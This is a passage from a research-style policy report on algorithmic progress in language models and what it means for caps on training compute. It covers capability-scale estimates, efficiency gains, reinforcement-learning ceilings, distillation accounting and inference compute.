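where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α is a constant for each test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 per cent. Since many models took several of the same tests, the fit can also compare models that have no test in common. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, at 2.65, so the step between them is 1.05 units.

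They then assume, much as Ruan and colleagues had found within model families, that

S = k·ln C + b,

where C is the training budget, k is what a fixed recipe gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a model trained on the same budget ends up Δb higher on the scale. A developer who only wants to match last year's model can instead use a smaller budget C′. Setting k·ln C′ + b + Δb equal to k·ln C + b gives

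C/C′ = e^(Δb/k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the same budget yielded about 0.3 units more each year, a little over a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

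### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. MIRI's technical governance team, which wrote the draft agreement with the 10^24 cap, estimated a yearly factor of 16 to 60. After three years, a developer would need about 23 times less compute at the lowest of these rates and 216,000 times less at the highest.

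The two estimates measure different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining and uses loss to measure model performance. MIRI's is a catch-up estimate of the least compute a later model needs to match a capability that a leading model has already reached. It reflects everything that helped the later developer, including post-training and answers copied from the earlier model.

The choice of method matters almost as much. Ho and colleagues tried several on their own data:

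| Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same k, following the best recipes instead of the best models | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Matching models of similar capability directly | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Much of the spread comes from dividing by k and then taking an exponential. Fitting the Llama 2 models gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4 a year, while fitting the Llama 3.1 models gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. A k fitted to all models together is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both larger budgets and better training recipes, so some of the improvement from recipes is counted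 as improvement from compute.

Direct matching avoids k but relies on very little data. Ho and colleagues sorted models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, followed the models that used less compute than any before them. The compute fell by a factor of 400 a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5 units, but by a factor of only 10 in the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7. To show how badly the method can go wrong, they compare GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

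The gain in capability at fixed compute can be estimated much more precisely than the compute factor. Across the three Llama families, it is between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, a fivefold range, while the compute factor's range is fiftyfold. Quoting progress as a compute factor therefore overstates the disagreement.

### Progress at fixed budgets

Ho and colleagues also measured the gain at fixed compute directly. They chose a budget, took a model that had been among the most capable when it came out, and collected later models trained on about the same compute, within a factor of √2 either way. Then they fitted a line through the successive record-holders. They did this for 19 budgets, and these are seven of them:

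| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Gain in capability units per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 × 10^23 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 × 10^24 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 8.9 × 10^24 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 × 10^25 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 × 10^26 | 3 | 1.2 |

The median rate of improvement across all 19 budgets is about 0.4 units a year. Near MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the rate is 0.3, so the best models trained on such a budget would take three and a half years to improve by as much as GPT-5 did over GPT-4.

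These data are weak, and Ho and colleagues trust them slightly less than their main estimate. A line through record-holders can only go up, so this method could not have shown a lack of progress at any budget. Records also tend to rise just because developers release more models. In the full list, neighbouring budgets share many models, so the 19 results are far from independent.

The gains also reflect more than better pretraining. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses more inference compute than its predecessors, and the capability scale doesn't adjust for that. The developers who got more out of 10^24 FLOP in these years could also learn from the designs, and sometimes the outputs, of much larger models that the industry was training. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have such models to learn from, so progress at the capped budget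 would probably be slower than in the table.

Even so, this is the most relevant evidence available on how much models could still improve under a cap on training compute. The estimate of 0.3 or 0.4 units a year would have to be very wrong for the true rate to be zero.

### Which inventions produced the gains

The 2024 study reported that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The older version's compute divided by the newer version's is called the compute-equivalent gain.

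Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main architecture for language before the transformer was introduced in 2017. When measured together, the changes made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers, which brought the total to about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

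These measurements were at around 10^15 FLOP, and the missing factor may come from gains that grow with the budget. Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) with the old method and A′·C^(−a′) with the new one. The new method reaches the old method's loss at a budget C′ for which

A′·C′^(−a′) = A·C^(−a),

so the saving C/C′ is proportional to C^(1 − a/a′). If the two exponents are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every budget. If a′ is larger than a, the saving grows as the budget does.

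Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters to see whether the compute saved by a better method grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, so its advantage grew. They also tested a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. Its scaling exponent was almost the same as the modern transformer's, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every scale.

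Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split of parameters and tokens | 352× |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every budget | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues think the rest of the 22,000, a factor of 6.5, could come from data, tokenizers, small inventions they did not test or errors in their exponents. The 2024 figure may also be too high. They cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that the link between budgets and measured efficiency could have inflated it about tenfold.

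If the study's largest transformer saw 20 tokens per parameter, its training budget was about 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extended the curves by five orders of magnitude. They checked that the first two changes still dominate if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But hardly anyone has published on how to scale LSTMs well, and a better-tuned LSTM would narrow the gap. The study also has no experiments on data. By one estimate it cites, most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the creators of a newer one claim a tenfold gain.

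### What this means for a fixed budget

If most gains grow with compute, historical yearly rates of progress are misleading for a capped budget. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on a larger budget each year. Although the developer invents nothing, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a constant factor of two.

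Notable models' training budgets have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so an advantage over the LSTM that rises 63 per cent a year slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Under a cap, gains that depend on increasing compute would stop once developers reached the permitted budget. The historical factor of 2.8 a year includes some of these gains, so it would overstate how fast pretraining could improve at a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods gave a factor of only about 20 in a decade, less than the 32 they attribute to better hardware.

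This partly supports the idea that a low cap also limits what better methods can add, but the cap would have to be very low. MIRI's 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the budget at which the calculated gain reached 3,360, and even the draft agreement's lower threshold of 10^22 is close to that budget. Developers at either level would have nearly all the benefit of the transformer. They would miss only any further growth in its advantage, or in that of some future method, at larger scales.

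The fixed-budget results from Ho and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the idea that methods improve slowly once compute stops growing. With their average k, a gain of 0.3 or 0.4 units a year at a constant budget corresponds to multiplying compute by 6 to 11 each year. The most likely explanation is that the two studies cover different things. Gundlach and colleagues study architecture and optimization in pretraining, and only up to 2023. Much of the improvement since then has come from reasoning models, which they leave out, and from post-training. A regulator has to consider all of these sources together, so slow progress in architecture is only partly reassuring.

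### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

A cap could also make new methods harder to find. A method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some might even make results worse there. Researchers who could not run large experiments would discard such methods.

Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make the same distinction between compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested both kinds on small GPT-style models. The compute-independent changes improved training, while the compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. This is what one would expect if some good ideas show no benefit in small experiments.

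The transformer's advantage, however, was visible in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the level at which MIRI's draft would start to monitor training. Hoffmann and colleagues found Chinchilla's split with runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP, but Porian and colleagues later recovered nearly the same rule without any run above about 10^20. They knew what answer to expect, which must have helped, but the small runs did contain the information needed to find it. So researchers with modest budgets could have found both of the large, scale-dependent gains in the table.

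In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half could have been developed under strict caps, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

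A few inventions matter far more than the rest, so a count of innovations does not show how much of the total gain would have survived a compute cap. The half that needed more compute might include the most important ones. The count also reflects what researchers did when compute was plentiful. Under a cap, they would have looked harder for ways to test ideas with less compute, and might have found some of the other half. For anyone who wants a cap to last, Barnett's result is a good argument for MIRI's proposed restrictions on research into algorithms.

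### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most studies of algorithmic progress have to compare models that differ in several ways at once. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, largely avoids this problem. Contestants train a small language model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28, and whoever does so fastest on eight H100 chips holds the record. The first run took about 45 minutes, and after 82 records the time is below two minutes.

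Together, the records amount to a speed-up of more than 22 times, although each cut the time by only about 4 per cent on average. Every contestant uses the same hardware and has to reach the same loss, so the speed-up can't come from bigger budgets or easier tests. This clearly shows that the first published recipe for a result can use far more compute than necessary.

But the contest measures time, and training time is the number of operations divided by the speed at which the chips perform them. Some records came from using this particular chip better, for instance with faster attention routines or lower-precision arithmetic, which shorten the run without removing operations. If such changes had doubled the chips' effective speed, the number of operations, which is all that matters for a law based on FLOP, would have fallen by a factor of about 11 instead of 22.

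The contest's runs are also tiny. Eight H100s at full rated speed perform about 2 × 10^19 operations in 45 minutes, so even the original run used less than a forty-thousandth of a 10^24-operation budget. Some of the tricks may not help larger models, just as Porian and colleagues' gains from tuning almost disappeared at larger budgets. Contestants also don't have to show that the model got better at anything except predicting web text.

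Contestants can test an idea in minutes on eight chips, half the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, so a limit on hardware would barely affect this kind of research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The latest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They tracked progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with the method from the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

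Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI, mainly as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the share at about 80 per cent, an estimate METR considers very uncertain.

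If compute kept growing at the old rate and contributed as much as before, all of the extra progress came from something other than compute. According to the *Rosetta Stone* figures, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 coming from better methods and 0.25 from growing budgets. At 1.9 times that total rate, models would improve by about 1.05 units a year, and methods would have to supply 0.8 of them, between two and three times as much as before. With the same k, that would be equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 100 each year instead of by 6. The factor of 100 is very rough, because the split describes the whole industry and k is so poorly known. But a doubling in the overall pace does imply a larger speed-up in whatever raises performance at a fixed budget.

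METR judges that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, after allowing for problems with the index. Infobae reports that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models, which outsiders cannot test, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no change in pace.

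*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's acceleration was about the same size and came in late 2025. Ho and colleagues had found a similar change in the leading models of all developers, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, starting in April 2024. They also warn that their method for finding such changes gives false alarms 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

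The two explanations differ most in what they predict. A one-off gain from reinforcement learning would eventually run out, whereas help from AI could grow as the AI improves. Under either explanation, Anthropic's models improved faster without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the idea that a compute budget fixes what a model can do.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves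 regulators not knowing whether the new methods would work just as well on 10^24 FLOP as on Anthropic's own budgets, which is the detail they would most need.

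## Post-training, distillation and compute borrowed from other models

Post-training can make a base model much more capable using a small fraction of its pretraining compute. Some of the gain comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and some comes from training on the outputs of larger models, whose own training compute was part of someone else's budget.

### How much pretraining an improvement replaces

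The compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues measured for parts of the transformer, started as a way to compare improvements made after pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a test score as much as the improvement did.

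One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so they estimated that the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

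That figure is on the high side. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 per cent of its compute, which would lower the bound from 20 to about 12. The tools also include a translation system and a question-answering system, which may themselves have taken a good deal of compute to train.

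The size of the gain also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human examples and preferences, using about 0.3 per cent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language tests. They took all their data from other people's papers and trust the overall pattern more than any single number. Most of the improvements they surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. They could not tell whether such gains grow or shrink as training budgets increase.

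### Reasoning training and GPT-5

Reasoning models improved performance on many more tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, the curve reaches the score of o1, the first reasoning model, at about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Across several tests and pairs of models, estimates of this multiple range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably took less than 20 per cent of the original compute.

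Gains of this size seem to be rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that AI companies often find 1.2-fold improvements but only occasionally a tenfold one.

Only part of the tenfold gain comes from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the halves are equal factors, each is about threefold. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from inference compute. The comparison also assumes that the two models differ only in reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Reasoning models did no better on about a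 tenth of the tests that Epoch AI checked.

OpenAI appears to have used such a gain to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the newer methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. GPT-5 in fact outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If Epoch AI is right about the two models' training compute, any cap set between the two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier releases, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer.

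These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

The saving may also be hard to repeat. Post-training used to take about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, so developers could multiply it without noticeably increasing the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would match pretraining after eight months, and further scaling would substantially increase total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the next GPT to use more training compute again.

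### Whether reinforcement learning can pass the base model's ceiling

Pachocki thinks post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. If reinforcement learning can't add any new ones, pretraining compute still sets a ceiling, and the gains above only bring the model closer to it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. If every answer to a problem is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98 per cent of batches of 16 will contain no correct answer.

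To look for the ceiling, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt, the chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

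Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts gradually fell. They concluded that the base model bounds the abilities of the trained one.

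With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. The answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of what a base model can do. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. Guessing therefore doesn't explain their result, although they could only read a small sample.

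Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a method called ProRL. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on varied reasoning tasks and reported that it developed solution strategies beyond those of the base model. On this view, Yue and colleagues had tested models whose training had stopped too early.

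Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested both claims on models that included the one from ProRL. Yang found that much of the published evidence that trained models fall behind their base models at some number of attempts was weak. All four checkpoints from Yue and colleagues' study did fall behind, but for three of them the difference could have been chance. The limit on answer length also matters, because base models ramble and run out of tokens more often. On the same 1,000 problems, one trained model never fell behind with a limit of 8,000 tokens but clearly did with 32,000.

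Yang then compared four trained models with their base models on 1,060 new competition problems, with the longer limit.

| Trained model | Lead over base, 1 attempt | Lead over base, 128 attempts | Clear crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

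The ProRL model does fall behind its base, but the 7B models show that this does not always happen. The losses come from a small group of problems. The ProRL model never solved 33 problems that its base solved at least once, and it solved at least once 11 problems that the base never did. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it finished correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

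The 11 new problems don't prove a new ability either, because a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail to solve it in 128 attempts more than half the time.

Yang also trained several versions of one base model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts on hard problems. The four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base after about 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems, although the drop below the base was statistically clear for only one of them. A version fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead of the base throughout and finished 24 problems ahead. Its training supplied solutions from outside, so it didn't have to find them itself. But the reinforcement-learning runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are a poor test of what longer training can do.

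Other recent results are harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, and concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. Those fractions look like 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the conclusion probably depends on a single problem. *KARL* (2026), in contrast, describes a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. That is a large gain, but the base model might still overtake the agent with more attempts. Yang's clear crossings were also consistent with the trained model leading at sixteen attempts and falling behind later.

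*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of steps the base model can already do. The formula for tasks with several steps shows how this could work. A model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a practical test to record a success. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the task 12 per cent of the time. People could call this either sharper use of old skills or a new ability, but for someone worried about what the model can do, the higher success rate matters more than the name.

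Even if the base model limits what post-training can achieve, post-trained models can fall well short of that limit. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A developer with a better algorithm could close much of that gap without more pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that base models with higher pass@k generally do better after reinforcement learning, so evaluators could test a base model with many attempts to help predict how it will perform after post-training. But they can only run this test once the model exists, and they could not make the same prediction from its compute budget alone.

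### ScaleRL and ceilings that move

Khatri and colleagues looked for a ceiling in a different way, by increasing the compute for reinforcement learning and watching where the score levelled off. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the score at which the curve levels off. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B near 2, as in some of the fits, a run gets 90 per cent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at about ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing to the score.

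ScaleRL, the best recipe found, followed its curve closely. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

The performance limit A depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team calculated the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The programs that generated the answers and trained the model had been rounding numbers differently, and the small mismatches had disturbed the training. Repeated ScaleRL runs gave values of A within about 0.02 of each other, so the increase was too large to be noise. A regulator who had taken 0.52 as the limit of the 8-billion-parameter model would have underestimated the model because of a rounding mismatch.

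The same fix made little difference to that model once the team had made all the other improvements, so the gains from each change can't just be added together. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling. So did a larger base model, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining therefore still matters a lot, even though it doesn't determine A by itself.

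The evidence for a plateau is also uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears later than most training runs reach. A formula with no plateau, in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, fits the earlier part about as well. That formula must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and ScaleRL's furthest forecast, for a larger model, reached about 2.8 times. These fits are useful for planning the next run, but they are weak evidence about the best score a base model could reach.

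### What a student gets from a teacher

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, gets past the base model's ceiling. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

A teacher can help during pretraining too. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next, such as "tea" after "she poured a cup of". A teacher might give "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.1, so the student learns from one sentence what would otherwise take many.

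Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much distillation helps. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1 per cent. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher usually makes a better student, but if the teacher is too strong for the student, the student can't imitate it well and ends up worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

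According to their results, distillation beats ordinary training when two conditions hold:

- the student's compute or data stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size;
- the teacher already exists, or has other uses that justify training it.

Above the threshold, ordinary training matches distillation, because with enough text a student can learn everything its size allows without a teacher. When the budget includes the teacher's training and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss. The gain from distillation therefore comes from the compute used to train the teacher, which the student's own budget doesn't include.

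### One student counted with and without its teacher

Busbridge and colleagues count compute in three parts. With N_S and D_S for the student's parameters and tokens, N_T and D_T for the teacher's, and the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token, the total is

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T.

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher on the student's text and train the student. For example, a student with 8 billion parameters might train on 160 billion tokens. Its teacher might be the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

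| What the budget includes | FLOP | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1 |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 3.0 × 10^22 | 4 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 6.2 × 10^23 | 80 |

If authorities counted only the student's training, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring of developers would start under MIRI's proposed agreement. Adding the compute used to run the teacher would put it above that threshold. The teacher's own training doesn't count under the EU rules.

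No figure is obviously correct. If a developer trained the teacher for this student alone, 6.2 × 10^23 is fair. If a hundred students share the teacher and each has to run it, dividing its training compute among them gives about 3.6 × 10^22 per student. If the teacher was already free to download, the new developer spends nothing on training it, but the student still benefits from the compute used to train it.

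The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the student could gain from a teacher. Ordinary training on 160 billion tokens would give the student a loss of 2.16, and unlimited text would lower that to 1.99. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation doesn't get past the loss that ordinary training reaches with unlimited data, so 1.99 is the lowest loss the student could reach with a teacher. A compute-optimal model would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach that loss, roughly 40 times the student's training compute. A real teacher would give less, but even a small part of that fortyfold gain would matter under a compute threshold that doesn't count teachers.

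This bound applies only to loss on ordinary text. The student could still improve greatly at a particular task if the teacher's outputs concentrate on it, as in the earlier arithmetic example.

### Synthetic data and models trained on each other

The teacher can generate text once, and developers can train any number of students on it later. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter teacher generates a billion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a developer fine-tunes the student on them for another 4.8 × 10^19. The total is 2.4 per cent of the student's training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations improved its results on a range of tests about as much as a tenfold increase in its training compute would have.

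A model can also write its own training data. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones using about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute. The method uses no larger model, but the checker adds information the model didn't have about which of its answers work, so the method resembles reinforcement learning. It works best where answers are easy to check.

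Developers can also combine the two sources. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's help with them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is good evidence that a developer can get past the base model's ceiling with a teacher's help, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could do so.

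It can be hard to say which compute belongs to which model. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. Some of V3's reasoning ability therefore came from reinforcement learning on another model. Comparing R1 with V3 to measure what post-training added misses that contribution. Attributing V3's abilities to its own pretraining budget also undercounts the compute behind them.

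A cap on new training runs would not remove existing models. DeepSeek-R1, which is over MIRI's proposed cap, is already available to download. Unless governments could also remove such models and the text they have generated, developers under the cap could keep using both to train new models.

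## How compute spent at inference adds to a fixed training budget

A developer stops spending compute on training when the model is finished, but anyone who has the model can keep spending compute on running it. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 91-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained on 10^24 FLOP, needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token. Ten million tokens of work on a single problem would take 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about two-millionths of the training budget. (The estimate leaves out the extra work of handling very long texts.)

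Extra compute at inference can have a very large effect in games. Ord (2025) recounts in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the finished AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose its moves directly and 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations first. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s. On the usual rating scale, this gap means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

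### Reasoning, sampling, search and tools

The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is to let the model reason for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, because each step builds on the ones before. The model may catch a mistake this way, but it may also change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model to revise its own solutions to school competition problems. At first, the model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers back into wrong ones.

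In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and a program, a vote or a second model picks one. Search combines parallel and sequential scaling. The model proposes several next steps, a second model called a verifier scores them, and the search continues from the most promising. Agents with tools can also get information that their parameters did not contain, for example by running a program and reading the error message.

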